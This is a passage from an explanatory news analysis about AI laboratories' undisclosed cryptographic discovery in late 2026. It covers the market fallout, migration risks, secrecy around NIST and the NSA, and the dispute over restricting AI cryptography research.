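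Investors also had little information. By the morning after the advisory, bitcoin's price was at a two-year low, according to *Prince*, Constantin's (2026) news report on the Cloudflare chief's remarks. The timing doesn't show how much of the fall the warning caused. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve called secp256k1, and Stone noted on December 8 that no laboratory or agency had said that curve was affected. Stone considered fraudulent offers to "migrate" coins a bigger risk to ordinary holders than the weakness itself.

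Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, compares a rushed migration to the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can take important systems offline, and operators may waste effort replacing algorithms that nobody has weakened.

### Who was told, and who decides

The companies said they test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time by finding weaknesses early. They also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. Both companies were bringing their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They did not explain why they withheld the algorithm's name as well as the method.

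Soghoian objects mainly to who controls the information. Cloudflare's chief executive could post on X about a briefing, while academic cryptographers who could have explained the matter largely stayed silent. As Soghoian understands it, those who know have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement, on December 3. The statement didn't name an algorithm, and NIST didn't link to it from its home page. That left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it because it also breaks codes.

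This distrust makes silence more damaging. Wang speculates that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 and that AI merely rediscovered it. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against this, but outsiders can't check either claim. Soghoian wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST speaking for the government. Independent experts could have corrected the mistaken link to the lattice papers on the first day without describing the attack, though each additional briefing would create a possible source of leaks.

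The dispute has since spread from publication to the research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continues. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian agrees that a halt would not work. Schneier expects OpenAI's own restrictions to help "for a few months, until the open-source models catch up".
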